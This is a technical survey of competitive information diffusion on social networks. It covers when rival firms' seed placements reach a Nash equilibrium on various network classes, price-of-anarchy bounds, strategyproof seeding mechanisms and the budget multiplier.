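*The Existence of a Pure Nash Equilibrium* (Fukuzono, Hanaka and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with nine people. Persons 1, 2 and 3 are all friends with one another. Person 4 is a friend of 1 and 2, person 5 of 2 and 3, and person 6 of 3 and 1. Person 7 is a friend of 1 and 4, person 8 of 2 and 5, and person 9 of 3 and 6.

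Suppose Red seeds 1 and Blue seeds 2. Persons 3 and 4 turn grey. Red wins 6 and 7 at the first step and then wins 9 via 6, for a total of four including its seed. Blue wins 5 and 8, for a total of three. The network looks the same after a rotation, so seed 2 beats seed 3 by four to three, and seed 3 beats seed 1 by the same score. The best reply to 1 is 3, the best reply to 3 is 2, and the best reply to 2 is 1, as in rock-paper-scissors. Fukuzono and colleagues check that no pair involving the other six people is stable either.

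### Paths and rings

On a path, two players settle next to each other in the middle. If seven nodes are numbered from one end, a seed on node 4 wins four nodes and a seed on node 5 wins three. The player on node 5 would also win three by moving to node 3, but no move would win that player more.

With three players, a path of six or more nodes has no equilibrium. If there is a gap between an end player and the middle one, the end player gains by closing it and still keeps every node behind their seed. Once the three seeds are adjacent, the middle player wins only one node, but at least two nodes are free on one side, so the middle player gains by moving there. For example, if the seeds are on 3, 4 and 5, moving from 4 to 2 wins two nodes but opens a new gap, which an end player then gains by closing. On five nodes, seeds on 2, 3 and 4 are stable because the middle player cannot win more than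 one node by moving.

With four or more players, a path again has an equilibrium. Bulteau and colleagues place the players in adjacent pairs, spaced evenly along the path. If the number of players is odd, they put the remaining player between two pairs. For example, four players on a path of eight nodes can seed nodes 2, 3, 6 and 7. Each wins two nodes, and nobody can win more by moving.

Enomoto and colleagues give exact conditions for an equilibrium on a path. Each end player must be next to another player. No gap between consecutive seeds may be longer than twice the smallest payoff, and neither end stretch may be longer than the smallest payoff. Otherwise, the player with that payoff would move there. No player may have an odd number of free nodes in the gaps on both sides, because each such gap has a grey node in the middle and the player could win one more node by moving one step to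 either side.

A ring has an equilibrium for any number of players, including three. In the three-player equilibrium, two players seed adjacent nodes and the third seeds a node roughly opposite. Because a ring has no ends, a player who moves towards one rival loses nodes to another.

### Trees, grids and hypercubes

Small and Mason (2013), in *Nash Equilibria for competitive information diffusion on trees*, proved that two players always have an equilibrium on a tree. When the players' seeds are adjacent, the edge between them cuts the tree in two and each player wins one side. The equilibrium that Enomoto and colleagues attribute to Small and Mason places the seeds at the two ends of the edge that cuts the tree most evenly. If Blue has the smaller side, Blue could do better only by moving to another friend of Red's seed with a larger branch behind it, but no such friend exists, because the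 edge to that friend would cut the tree more evenly.

With more than two players, an equilibrium is no longer guaranteed. One counterexample has k players on a hub with k − 1 legs, each at least three nodes long. In an equilibrium, every leg must have a player, because otherwise the player with the smallest payoff would gain by moving to the empty leg. The outermost player on each leg must also have another player on the next node towards the hub, or they would gain by moving inwards. The only arrangement that meets both conditions has one player on the hub and one on the first node of each leg. But the hub player then wins only one node and would gain by moving to the second node of a leg. Bulteau and colleagues also found trees with only ⌊3k/2⌋ + 2 nodes that have no equilibrium for k players.

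Etesami and Başar show that two players on a rectangular grid are in equilibrium exactly when their seeds are adjacent and as central as possible. Players who are apart gain by moving closer together, and if an adjacent pair is off-centre, one of them gains by moving to the other's more central side. Roshanbin conjectured that three players on a grid have no equilibrium, and Bulteau and colleagues proved this for every grid with at least five nodes on each side. If the players are far apart, one of them gains by moving closer. If all three are within a 3 × 3 square, a long check of cases shows that one of them always has a profitable move, though which move depends on where the square lies. Simulations by Bulteau and colleagues suggest that four players have no equilibrium on grids larger than 6 × 6 either.

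In a hypercube of dimension d, each node is a string of d zeros and ones, and two nodes are neighbours if their strings differ in one place. Two players are in equilibrium exactly when their seeds differ in an odd number of places. No node is then equally far from both seeds, so none turns grey and each player wins half the network, the most either can win against any rival seed. Bulteau and colleagues show that four players can also be in equilibrium, by seeding two adjacent nodes and the nodes opposite them. In dimension 4, each wins four of the 16 nodes. They left open whether three players, or more than four, can be in equilibrium.

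### Networks full of triangles

Friends of friends are often friends, so Fukuzono and colleagues looked at chordal networks, where every ring of four or more people has a link between two members who aren't next to each other on the ring. The nine-person network above is chordal but has no equilibrium for two players, so being chordal doesn't guarantee one. Being strongly chordal, a stricter condition, doesn't guarantee one either, because a strongly chordal network of 12 people has none. Networks in three narrower classes always have an equilibrium for two players.

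A split network has a core in which everybody knows everybody, and outsiders who know only core members. Both players seed the core, and the rest of the core turns grey. Fukuzono and colleagues show that the number of people each player wins then equals the number of friends its seed has that the rival's seed lacks. When a player moves its seed within the core, its payoff therefore changes by the same amount as the number of people who have a friend among the seeds. That number is a potential, so the potential argument that failed for diameter two works here.

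A block network is made of fully connected groups that join at single people, so the groups form a tree. When both players seed the same group, each wins its own seed's branch, which is the seed and everyone connected to the group through it. In equilibrium, the players choose the group whose second-largest branch is largest, and each takes one of that group's two largest branches.

In the third class, interval networks, each person is a stretch of a line, and two people are friends if their stretches overlap. Some best reply always overlaps the rival's seed, so one can look for an equilibrium among overlapping pairs of seeds. A pair that makes the smaller payoff as large as possible is an equilibrium, given further rules for ties. However, Fukuzono and colleagues give a network of seven people whose only equilibrium has seeds that are not friends.

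Small and Mason's *Information diffusion on the iterated local transitivity model of online social networks* (2013) studies a network that grows by repeatedly giving every person a copy, who befriends them and all their friends. An equilibrium in which the seeds aren't adjacent remains an equilibrium however much the network grows, while other equilibria may be lost.

| Network | Two players | Three or more players |
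|---|---|---|
| Path | Always | Always, except three players on six or more nodes |
| Ring | Always | Always |
| Tree | Always | Not always |
| Grid | Always | Never for three players if both sides are at least five |
| Hypercube | Always | Always for four players; other cases left open |
| Split | Always | Not covered by the proof |
| Block or interval | Always | Not always, since paths belong to both classes |
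| Chordal | Not always | Not always, since paths are chordal |
| Diameter two | Not always | Guaranteed only under stronger conditions |

### Deciding for an arbitrary network

Etesami and Başar prove that deciding whether an equilibrium exists is NP-hard, but their proof relies on the number of players growing with the network. With only two players, a computer can simply check every pair of seeds. The proof starts from the problem of deciding whether 3m given numbers can be sorted into m groups of three with equal sums. Their network represents each number by a set of followers of proportional size, and each possible triple of numbers by a promoter who influences the three matching sets. A separate part of the network, using a design from Takehara and colleagues, joins nine star-shaped groups so that two players there have no equilibrium.

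There are m + 1 players. If the numbers can be divided into m equal shares, m players can take promoters with equal shares of the crowds, and the last can have the stars alone. Etesami and Başar size the stars so that a player with a full share would lose by joining the player already there, while a player with less than a full share would gain. If no equal division exists, some player always has a reason to join the stars, and the players there keep moving in response to each other without ever settling. An equilibrium therefore exists exactly when the puzzle has a solution.

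For a fixed number of players k, a network of n people has about n^k combinations of seeds to check. *Competitive Diffusion on Weighted Graphs* proves that deciding whether an equilibrium exists is W[1]-hard in k when some people can count for more than others. Unless the complexity classes FPT and W[1] are equal, any algorithm for this problem therefore has a running time in which the exponent of n depends on k.

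Etesami and Başar give two conditions that any two-player equilibrium must meet. First, both seeds must lie in the same block, a part of the network that stays connected if any one of its members leaves. Otherwise somebody else lies on every route between the seeds, and one player gains by moving to such a person. Second, each player's payoff must be at least (n − 1)/d, where n is the number of people in the network and d is the number of friends the rival's seed has. Every other person is closer to one of those d friends than to the seed, so moving to the best of them wins at least that many people. If Red seeds a person with nine friends in a network of 1,000, Blue must win at least 111 people in any equilibrium.

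### Random networks

Etesami and Başar also studied Erdős–Rényi networks, in which each pair of people is linked independently with probability p. They choose values of p for which isolated people are unlikely but the diameter is above two. They show that in large networks of this kind, two players with randomly placed seeds each expect at least 1/(5p) adopters. With a million people and an average of 20 friends each, that would be 10,000 adopters, or 1 per cent of the network. The result concerns random seeds, so it doesn't show that an equilibrium exists.

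They also claim that each player's payoff is almost certainly close to its average as the network grows. To prove this, they reveal the network one person at a time and assume that each new person changes a player's expected payoff by at most one. That isn't true in general, because learning that somebody is a friend of Red's seed can add a whole branch to Red's expected payoff. The claim therefore needs a different proof.

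### When one friend isn't enough

Several of these conclusions depend on everybody needing only one adopting friend. With higher thresholds, the closer player can lose. Suppose v needs two friends with the same product. One of v's friends is Red's seed, and two others are friends of Blue's seed. Blue converts those two at step 1 and v at step 2, although Red's seed is closer to v.

The guarantee for paths and trees also fails. One example is a line of seven people in which persons 4 and 6 need two adopting friends and everybody else needs one. A single seed placed elsewhere can never convert 4 or 6, but either can be a seed and pass the product on, so the product can spread from them to their neighbours but not the other way.

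If Red seeds 4 and Blue seeds 3, Blue wins persons 1 to 3 and Red wins only 4 and 5. Red does better by moving to 6, where it wins 5, 6 and 7. Blue then moves to 4 and wins persons 1 to 4, while 5 turns grey. Red now has only 6 and 7, so it moves to 3 and wins three people. The players have now swapped their starting places, and the cycle begins again. None of the other pairs is stable either, although the same line always has an equilibrium when each person needs only one friend to adopt first.

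The instability results fail if everybody needs two adopting friends before they adopt. One seed per player then converts nobody, so each player wins only its own seed and any choice of different seeds is stable, even for three players on a large grid. Players need more seeds before anything can spread, and whether an equilibrium exists is then the harder problem that Tzoumas and colleagues studied.

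## How much total spread is lost at equilibrium

Two ratios measure how much total spread is lost when rivals compete. The price of anarchy is the largest possible total spread divided by the total spread at the worst equilibrium. The price of stability uses the best equilibrium instead. On the three-node line where Red wins every tie, the largest possible spread is 3 and the only equilibrium has an average spread of 2.5, so both ratios are 3/2.5 = 1.2.

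Goyal and colleagues interpret the price of anarchy as the most that total spread could increase if the rivals merged. The price of stability is the loss that remains even if somebody steers the firms to the best equilibrium. Both ratios count every adopter equally, whichever product they choose. He and Kempe point out that this assumes people benefit from having either product. Some papers invert the ratio, so a price of 1/2 there means the same as a price of 2 here.

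### Valid utility games

The main tool for bounding the loss is a class of games that Vetta introduced in 2002, called valid utility games. A seeding game belongs to the class if it meets three conditions:

- Total spread depends only on which nodes have seeds, not on who owns them, and is monotone and submodular in that set.
- Each firm's spread is at least its marginal contribution, the amount by which the total would fall if the firm withdrew.
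- The firms' spreads add up to no more than the total, which is always true when each person adopts only one product.

Every equilibrium of a valid utility game reaches at least half of the largest possible total. To prove this for two firms, let R and B be the seeds of Red and Blue at an equilibrium, and let R* and B* be the seeds that give the largest total, OPT. Write σ for the total spread of a set of seeds. Red does not gain by switching to R*, so

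Red's spread ≥ σ(R* ∪ B) − σ(B) ≥ σ(R* ∪ R ∪ B) − σ(R ∪ B).

The first inequality holds because Red would win at least its marginal contribution after switching. The second is submodularity, since R* adds less when R is also present. In the same way, Blue does not gain by switching to B*, so

Blue's spread ≥ σ(R ∪ B*) − σ(R) ≥ σ(R* ∪ B* ∪ R ∪ B) − σ(R* ∪ R ∪ B).

Adding the two lines cancels σ(R* ∪ R ∪ B). The equilibrium total is therefore at least σ(R* ∪ B* ∪ R ∪ B) − σ(R ∪ B), which is at least OPT minus the equilibrium total. Hence OPT is at most twice the equilibrium total. With more firms, the proof uses one such line for each firm.

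The proof considers only one alternative for each firm, the seeds it has in the best placement, which does not depend on what the rivals are doing. Roughgarden (2015), in *Intrinsic Robustness of the Price of Anarchy*, calls this kind of proof a smoothness argument and shows that its bound extends automatically to mixed and coarse equilibria. The bound extends because the inequalities still hold when averaged over a lottery.

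The same steps cover firms that reply well but not perfectly. If each firm wins at least a fraction c of what its best response would win, the total is at least c times the difference between OPT and the total, so the loss factor is at most 1 + 1/c. If the firms' replies only meet the greedy guarantee of about 63 per cent, this bound is about 2.58.

Firms may know their own budgets but not their rivals'. *The power of mediators* (Fujii, 2025) extends valid utility games to this kind of private information and compares equilibria with the choices of a planner who knows everything. The bound of 2 still holds if the firms' private information is independent and each firm plays its best response in expectation, given what it knows. If the information is correlated, the worst-case loss grows in proportion to the square root of the number of firms.

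### A bound of 4 for concave switching

Goyal and colleagues proved the first bound for the switching-selection model in the 2012 version of their paper. They showed that the price of anarchy is at most 4 on every network if two firms compete, switching is concave and selection is linear. Their proof uses a coupling that compares a run with both firms to a run with Red alone, and does not rely on valid utility games.

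Suppose a person has 100 neighbours, of whom 16 have Red and 9 have Blue, and let f(x) = √x. With both firms present, the person adopts with probability √0.25 = 0.5 and then picks Red with probability 16/25, so they adopt Red with probability 0.32 and Blue with probability 0.18. Without Blue, they adopt Red with probability √0.16 = 0.4. The same random number, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, can decide the outcome in both cases.

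| Random number | Both firms present | Red alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.32 | Red | Red |
| 0.32 to 0.40 | Blue | Red |
| 0.40 to 0.50 | Blue | No adoption |
| 0.50 to 1 | No adoption | No adoption |

Whenever Red wins a person against Blue, it would also win that person if Blue were absent. And anyone who would adopt with only Red present also adopts one of the two products when both firms are present. Goyal and colleagues show that both patterns persist from one update to the next, so a firm's spread never falls when its rival leaves, and the two firms together always reach at least as many people as either would alone.

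Let Red be the firm with the larger budget, and take any equilibrium. The best placement consists of one seed set for Red and one for Blue, and at least one of these sets would reach OPT/2 or more alone. Red's budget is large enough for either set, so suppose Red switches to the better one while Blue keeps its equilibrium seeds. The firms then reach at least OPT/2 together, so one of them wins at least OPT/4. If that firm is Red, it must already win at least OPT/4 at the equilibrium, because otherwise it would gain by switching. If it is Blue, its seeds would win at least OPT/4 without Red, and the equilibrium total is at least what Blue's seeds would win alone. In both cases, the equilibrium total is at least OPT/4.

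Selection need not be exactly linear. The proof requires only that total adoption depends on the combined share of adopters alone and that a rival's presence never raises a firm's chance of gaining an adopter at a single update. With f(x) = x^r, where r is at most 1, and the Tullock selection function with exponent s, both conditions hold for every s between r and 1. If s is above 1, a few Blue neighbours help Red, because they make a person more likely to adopt while taking almost none of Red's share. If s is below r, a Blue majority helps a small Red minority, because Red gains more from the adoption Blue triggers than it loses to Blue.

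With m firms, the same approach gives a bound of 2m for concave switching and linear selection, so the bound weakens as more firms enter.

### From 4 to 2 with a copy of the network for each update

He and Kempe reduced the bound to 2 for any number of firms by showing that the switching-selection model with concave switching and linear selection is a valid utility game. The difficult part is proving that total spread is submodular. Mossel and Roch's theorem would imply this, but it does not cover fresh draws.

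The solution is a time-expanded network, which contains a separate copy of every person for each point in the update schedule. If the schedule has ℓ updates, the network has ℓ + 1 layers, and the firms' seeds go in the first. A copy in layer t has the same status as that person's copy in layer t − 1, unless it is the person's turn to update and they have not yet adopted. In that case, the copy in layer t can adopt under the switching function, based on which neighbours adopted in layer t − 1.

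Each copy has its own threshold and uses it only once, so redrawing a person's threshold is equivalent to giving each of that person's copies a fixed threshold. The number of adopters in the last layer has the same distribution as in the original process. Mossel and Roch's theorem therefore applies, so total spread is submodular. Which product people adopt does not matter here, because the switching function depends on Red and Blue adopters combined.

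The remaining step is to show that each firm wins at least its marginal contribution. He and Kempe use a coupling like the one in the table to show that when one firm withdraws, no other firm's spread falls. The total can therefore drop by no more than the withdrawing firm's own spread. To handle several seeds on one person, they add a node for each seed that a firm could place there, which makes every strategy an ordinary set of nodes.

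The theorem also allows some people to count for more than others, and influence to depend on which neighbours have adopted, not just how many. He and Kempe leave open the case where the switching rule is not submodular but rivals still never help each other. With linear selection, for example, this can happen when f(x)/x never rises but f is not concave everywhere. The best bound they know for N firms in that case is 2N.

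### Crowding onto one star

He and Kempe show that the bound of 2 is tight, using a network of N isolated people and a star whose centre is linked to N leaves. Each of N firms has one seed, and a person adopts as soon as any neighbour has. If every firm seeds the centre, all N + 1 people in the star adopt, and each firm expects to win (N + 1)/N of them. A firm that moved its seed elsewhere would win only one person, so no firm moves. Total spread is largest, at 2N, when one firm seeds the centre and the other N − 1 seed different isolated people.

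The ratio of optimal to equilibrium spread is 2N/(N + 1) for N firms. It is 4/3 with two firms and about 1.82 with ten, and it approaches 2 as N grows. This equilibrium is unique, as He and Kempe show, so the price of stability is the same.

Larger budgets can make the loss greater for two rivals. The following extension is not in He and Kempe's paper. Give each firm B seeds, let the star have 4B people including its centre, and add at least 2B isolated people. Suppose both firms stack all their seeds on the centre, so that each expects 2B adopters. If Red keeps k seeds there and puts the others on isolated people, it expects

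4B × k/(B + k) + (B − k).

This never falls as k rises to B, so Red does best by keeping all its seeds on the centre. Putting some of them on leaves would be worse than putting them on isolated people, because the leaves will adopt anyway. The pair is therefore an equilibrium.

For example, if two firms each place all ten of their seeds in a star of 40 people, each expects to win 20 people. If Red moves one seed to an isolated person, it wins that person, but its expected share of the star falls to 40 × 9/19, or about 18.95, so its expected total falls to about 19.95. The placement that maximises total spread puts one seed on the centre and the other 19 on isolated people, and reaches 59 people instead of 40.

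In general the ratio is (6B − 1)/(4B), which tends to 3/2 as budgets grow. A star of 4B − 2 people gives exactly 3/2 for every B, although each firm is indifferent about moving one seed. For two rivals, the worst-case ratio therefore lies between 3/2 and the proved limit of 2.

The firms crowd together because a seed at the centre wins people from the rival without adding anyone to the total. In what Vetta called a basic utility game, each firm's payoff equals its marginal contribution to the total, so a firm that moves a seed gains exactly what the total gains. The placement with the greatest total spread is therefore an equilibrium, and the price of stability is 1.

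### Convex switching

If the first few adopting neighbours have little effect, the loss has no general limit. Goyal and colleagues give an example with two separate groups, one of 10 people and one of 100. Each group has two people who both influence everyone else in it. Each firm has one seed, and everybody updates once.

When switching and selection are both linear, the firms seed the two influential people in the large group and win all 100 people there, the largest possible total. Suppose instead that a person adopts with probability below 1/25 when only half of their neighbours have adopted. If the firms have seeded the two influential people in the small group, each wins 5 people. A firm that moved alone to the large group would expect to win fewer than 1 + 98/25 = 4.92 people, so neither moves. Together they win 10 people when they could have won 100, so the price of anarchy is 10.

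This is a coordination failure, because seeding the two influential people in the large group is also an equilibrium. The price of stability is therefore still 1.

Goyal and colleagues also found networks where every equilibrium is bad, however slight the convexity. These networks have many layers, and everyone in one layer influences everyone in the next. Applied over many layers, even a nearly linear function becomes close to all or nothing. If the whole first layer adopts, so does every later layer. But if f(x) = x^1.1 and only 90 per cent of the first layer adopts, about 76 per cent adopt ten layers later, 16 per cent after 30 layers and almost nobody after 50.

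Suppose Red has one seed and Blue has nine. The large part of the network starts with ten people and leads through many layers to an enormous crowd, which the firms can reach only by seeding all ten. The other part is a single hub and its followers, with slightly more than a tenth as many people as the large part. If both firms seeded the ten people, Red would expect to win a tenth of the large part, but it can win slightly more by seeding the hub. Blue's nine seeds cannot reach the crowd without Red's, so Blue puts them all on the hub too. Red still prefers to stay, because a tenth of the hub's followers is more than it could win elsewhere.

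This is the only equilibrium, and it reaches about a tenth of the people who could have adopted. The loss can be increased without limit by giving Blue more seeds. The 2012 version of the paper proved this only for the price of anarchy, and Heidari later extended it to the price of stability. With linear selection and f(x) = x^r, the loss is therefore at most a factor of 2 when r is at most 1, and unbounded when r is above 1.

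### Fixed thresholds

With fixed thresholds, the price of anarchy and the price of stability can both be almost as large as possible for a network of a given size. Suppose m firms have k seeds each in a network of |V| people. At a pure equilibrium the firms together hold at least their own mk seeds, so the price of anarchy can't exceed |V|/(mk). Tzoumas and colleagues show that it can reach this bound. Even at diffusion depth 2, the price of stability can be at least k/(k + 1) times the bound, so the best equilibrium reaches no more than m(k + 1) people.

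A network of 1,000 people shows how this can happen with two firms and one seed each. Person a influences b and c, who each adopt if a does. Person b also influences d. The remaining 996 people adopt a product only if both b and c have it. Red wins all ties.

If Red seeds a, Blue's best response is b, which wins Blue b and d. Red then has only a and c, and nobody in the crowd adopts. Red can't win more than two people against a seed on b, so this pair of seeds is an equilibrium, and it is the only one. If Blue had seeded d instead, everyone would have adopted, so the price of stability is 1,000/4 = 250. The game is far from a valid utility game, because Blue's seed on b lowers the total from 1,000 to 4.

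Tzoumas and colleagues also claim that no spread is lost at the best equilibrium when two firms have one seed each and the diffusion depth is 1. This can't be right as printed. Suppose two hubs have ten followers each, with none in common, and a third hub influences six of each hub's followers. Any one hub is enough to convert a follower. Red seeds the third hub and wins 13 people, whatever Blue does with the other two hubs. Blue then wins 5 by seeding either of them. The total is 18, but seeding the first two hubs would have won 22, so the price of stability is about 1.22.

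The loss in this case is still at most a factor of 2. Red can always come within one person of the largest ideal spread, and Blue wins at least its own seed. The equilibrium total is therefore at least the largest ideal spread, and two seeds can't reach more than twice that.

Competition can also make the product with the best reputation spread less than a rival's. With two firms, Red, which has the better reputation, never wins fewer people than Blue at a pure equilibrium, because it could copy Blue's seeds and win every tie. This guarantee does not hold with three firms. In an example from Tzoumas and colleagues with five seeds per firm, the firm with the best reputation can win 8 people, the second 109 and the third 6. If the first and third firms merged and withdrew the third firm's product, the remaining two-firm game would have a single equilibrium, in which the firm with the best reputation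 would win 109 people.

### Kept random thresholds

He and Kempe warn that their theorem does not extend to most natural competitive models in which nodes keep their random thresholds. In these models, rivals can help each other and total spread can fail to be submodular.

Fotakis and colleagues recover the bound of 2 for kept thresholds when switching is linear and only the newest adopters influence which product a person picks. In the live-edge view, the total is the spread of a single product from all the seeds, so it is submodular. If a person adopts only because Red has seeds in the network, tracing live edges backwards from that person leads only to Red's seeds, so the person adopts Red. Red therefore wins everybody it adds to the total. The bound holds for any number of firms and for coarse equilibria, and a version of He and Kempe's star shows that it is tight.

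Under the weight-proportional rule, total spread is again the same as for a single planner, but a firm can win far fewer adopters than it adds to the total. Suppose a Red seed influences v with a weight of 0.9, and a Blue seed reaches v one step later through another person, whose weight is 0.1. A further 1,000 people copy v. Without Blue, v adopts with probability 0.9, and with Blue it always adopts, so Blue adds about 102 adopters on average, including its seed and the person in between. But v has only a 0.1 chance of not having adopted Red before Blue's influence arrives, and then only a 0.1 chance of choosing Blue. Blue therefore wins v with probability 0.01, so its own spread is about 12, and Red gets the other 90 or so.

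This rules out Vetta's proof. The proof of Goyal and colleagues fails too, because it assumes that Blue's seeds would win at least as many people if Red were absent. Neither He and Kempe nor Fotakis and colleagues give a limit on the loss under the weight-proportional rule, or a family of networks on which the loss grows without limit, and whether such a limit exists appears to be an open question. Both theorems also exclude the separated-threshold rule, because the total spread under that rule depends on who owns which seeds.

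### Letting the platform place the seeds

A social network platform could avoid these equilibria by placing the seeds itself. In Borodin and colleagues' work on strategyproof mechanisms, each firm tells the platform how many seeds it wants, and the platform must supply that number while trying to maximise total spread. Firms then don't need to know the network or find an equilibrium. On the star of 40 people, for example, the platform could put one seed on the centre and the others on isolated people.

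A natural method is to give the firms turns in some order, one turn per seed, and at each turn choose the node that raises total spread the most. If total spread is monotone and submodular, this method reaches at least half of the largest possible total, whatever the order. But a firm may do better by asking for fewer seeds than its budget allows.

Suppose two hubs influence the same ten followers, and a third hub influences four others. Each seeded hub reaches each of its followers with probability 0.9. If both firms reach a follower, the follower chooses between them by a fair coin flip. In this one-way version of an example from Borodin and colleagues, only followers count towards a firm's spread, and firm A takes all its turns first.

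If each firm asks for one seed, A gets one of the large hubs and expects 9 followers. The platform gives B the small hub because that adds 3.6 followers, whereas the other large hub would add only 0.9. If A asks for two seeds, it gets a large hub and the small one, and B gets the other large hub. A then expects 3.6 followers from the small hub but only 4.95 from the ten it shares with B, for a total of 8.55. A therefore prefers to ask for one seed, even if a second were free.

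A mechanism is strategyproof if no firm can raise its expected spread by asking for fewer seeds. For two firms, Borodin and colleagues achieve this by choosing the order of turns at random, with probabilities built up from those for smaller requests. When firm A requests a seeds and firm B requests b, the platform either takes an order for a − 1 and b and adds a turn for A, or takes one for a and b − 1 and adds a turn for B. They prove that some mixture of the two always leaves neither firm worse off for having asked for one more seed. Each pair of requests needs at most three orders, so the computation takes polynomial time.

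In the example with three hubs, the procedure gives B the first turn when each firm asks for one seed. A then gets the small hub and expects 3.6 followers. If A asks for two seeds, it expects 8.55, so it no longer has a reason to hide its demand. If B asks for two seeds instead, the order becomes B, A, B, and B's expected spread rises from 9 to 9.9. Every order reaches at least half of the best total, so the random choice among them does too.

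With three or more firms, the platform can use a simpler method if we also assume that the total spread doesn't depend on how the firms divide the seeds, and that each firm's spread doesn't depend on how its rivals divide theirs. The platform chooses all the seeds greedily and then deals them out at random. Borodin and colleagues prove that a firm's expected share of the total then equals its share of the seeds. If three firms ask for five, three and two seeds, they expect 50, 30 and 20 per cent of the total. Asking for another seed raises a firm's share and can't lower the total, so no firm gains by asking for less. The total is at least 63 per cent of the best possible. The method can fail with only two firms, because the proof needs a third firm for comparison.

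If allocations also cannot give the same person to two firms, the guarantee for two firms falls from a half to a third, and the proof works only if the model treats the firms alike.

All these mechanisms assume that an extra seed for one firm never helps another. Borodin and colleagues show why this assumption is needed, using an example with two possible seeds. Seed A gives its owner one adopter and the rival a very large number, N, while seed B gives each firm one. If both firms ask for one seed, the firm that gets A wins 2 adopters and the other wins N + 1. The firm with A would do better to ask for nothing, because the platform would then have to give A to its rival to keep the total high, and the firm would win N adopters without placing a seed. No strategyproof mechanism can guarantee a fixed fraction of the best total in such cases. The guarantees therefore don't cover the weight-proportional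 rule.

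## Where rivals place their seeds and what a larger budget buys

Rivals seed the same star when no other place in the network is as valuable. When several places are equally good, rivals may share one or spread out, depending largely on the switching function f, which gives the chance that a person adopts anything.

### Apart or together

Goyal and colleagues show this on their network of identical groups, where a few influential people in each group share the same N followers and everyone updates once. Suppose there are two groups, each with two influential people, and Red and Blue have one seed each. If the firms seed different groups, half of each follower's neighbours have adopted, so each firm wins f(1/2) × N followers. If they seed the two influential people in one group, everybody in that group adopts and each firm wins N/2 followers.

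| Switching function | Each firm's followers if apart | Each firm's followers if together |
|---|---|---|
| √x (concave) | 0.71N | 0.50N |
| x (linear) | 0.50N | 0.50N |
| x² (convex) | 0.25N | 0.50N |

With concave switching, a second seed in the same group adds little, so the firms seed different groups. With convex switching, each firm needs the other's seed to get its own followers to adopt, so they seed the same group. In both cases, the firms' choice also produces more total adoption than the alternative.

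The selection function g, which gives the chance that an adopter picks a particular product, makes no difference here because followers in a shared group have one neighbour with each product. It matters once one firm can outnumber the other. Suppose again that Red has two seeds, Blue has one and each group has three influential people, but now there are three groups and switching is linear. Red wins 0.67N and Blue 0.33N unless Red puts both seeds in Blue's group, in which case the split depends on the exponent s of the Tullock function.

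| Selection | Red, with both seeds in Blue's group | Blue |
|---|---|---|
| Equalising (s = 1/2) | 0.59N | 0.41N |
| Linear (s = 1) | 0.67N | 0.33N |
| Polarising (s = 2) | 0.80N | 0.20N |

Under equalising selection, Blue would gain by joining a pair of Red seeds. Red avoids this by putting its seeds in different groups, and then neither firm can gain by moving. Under polarising selection, Red gains by moving to Blue's group and Blue gains by moving away, so the only equilibria are mixed. In one of them, Blue picks one of the three groups at random, and Red does the same and puts both its seeds there. They pick the same group a third of the time, so on average Red wins about 0.71N and Blue 0.29N. With more groups, they would pick the same one less often.

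When the switching function f is strongly convex, Blue does better to stay in Red's group. If f(x) = x², for example, Blue wins 0.20N there but only 0.11N in a group by itself. More generally, when f(x) = x^r and s = 2, all three seeds share a group in equilibrium if r is above about 1.46.

Goyal and colleagues also state that under concave switching the firms always put every seed in a separate group, whatever the selection function. They show that no other arrangement can be an equilibrium, but not that this one is. With r = 0.9 and s = 2, Red wins 0.74N from separate groups but could win 0.80N by moving both seeds into Blue's group, so there is no pure equilibrium. The separate arrangement is stable only if r is below about 0.83. The claim holds when selection is linear or equalising, because a firm that places more seeds than its rival in a shared group then gets no more than its proportional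 share.

With equal budgets, neither firm is the natural pursuer, but selection still affects where they place their seeds. Suppose each firm has two seeds and each group has four influential people. If all four seeds are in one group, each firm wins N/2. Under equalising selection with s = 1/2 and linear switching, Red can raise its share to 0.56N by moving one seed to an empty group, because selection favours its remaining seed, which is now in the minority. The firms can settle instead on two groups with one Red and one Blue seed in each. If switching is convex, with f(x) = x², the same move would leave Red with only 0.30N, so all four seeds stay together. With linear selection and convex switching, every seed in a group earns its owner the same amount, and that amount rises with the number of seeds in the group, so all the seeds end up in one group whatever the budgets.

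Goyal and colleagues suggest that social networking services probably have convex switching and polarising selection, because a service is of little use until many friends have joined and people can't easily move their contacts between services. They suggest concave switching and linear or equalising selection for televisions, which were useful from the start. These are judgements about the products, not estimates from data. If only a few people in the network are influential, firms compete for them even under concave switching.

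### The budget multiplier

Red had twice Blue's budget in the chase between three groups but won about 2.5 times as many followers. Goyal and colleagues measure this kind of amplification with the budget multiplier, which is

(Red's spread / Blue's spread) ÷ (Red's budget / Blue's budget),

where Red has the larger budget and the firms play the equilibrium that makes the figure largest. A multiplier of 1 means that spread is proportional to budget. In the chase, the mixed equilibrium gives about 1.2.

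The figure can be far higher. Suppose three hubs each influence everyone else in a large network, everyone updates once, and Red again has two seeds to Blue's one. With linear switching and selection, the firms seed the three hubs, Red wins two thirds of the people and Blue wins one third, and the multiplier is 1. Now suppose switching is convex, and a person with only two adopting hubs adopts with probability 1/25. If the firms seed all three hubs, everyone still adopts, but Blue's share is g(1/3).

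Blue may leave its seed where it is even when its share is very small. If it moved the seed to one of Red's hubs, only two hubs would have adopted, so people would adopt with probability 1/25. Blue would win the contested hub half the time, and would then win half of those adopters, for an expected 1 per cent of the network. Blue therefore has no reason to move as long as g(1/3) is at least 1/100. When g(1/3) is exactly 1/100, Red has twice Blue's budget and wins 99 times as many people, so the multiplier is 49.5.

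Convex switching keeps Blue's seeds where they are, but the size of the gap depends on the selection function. Under the Tullock function with s = 2, Blue's share is 1/5 and the multiplier is only 2. A multiplier near 50 requires s to be about 6.6.

### Tracing adoptions back to seeds

The multiplier is at most 2 at every pure equilibrium on every network when switching is concave and selection is linear. He and Kempe bound the loss of total spread under the same conditions. Goyal and colleagues prove the limit on the multiplier by crediting each adoption to one seed.

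In an equilibrium where Red has ten seeds and Blue has two, suppose Red's seeds spread without Blue and each has its own label. Each person who adopts copies the label of a randomly chosen neighbour who has already adopted, so every adopter has exactly one label. If Red alone would win 1,000 people, the average seed gets credit for 100, and the two best seeds together for at least 200.

If Blue copies those two seeds while Red keeps all ten, no new people have seeds, so the total spread is the same as when Red was alone. Under linear selection, a person picks each product with the same probability as if they copied a random adopting neighbour, so the firm that owns a seed wins everyone who carries that seed's label. Blue wins each contested seed with probability 1/2 and therefore expects at least 100 people. At the equilibrium, Blue must already expect at least 100, or it would switch to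 these two seeds. Red expects at most 1,000 at the equilibrium, because under these rules a rival's presence never helps a firm. Red, with five times Blue's budget, therefore has at most ten times Blue's spread.

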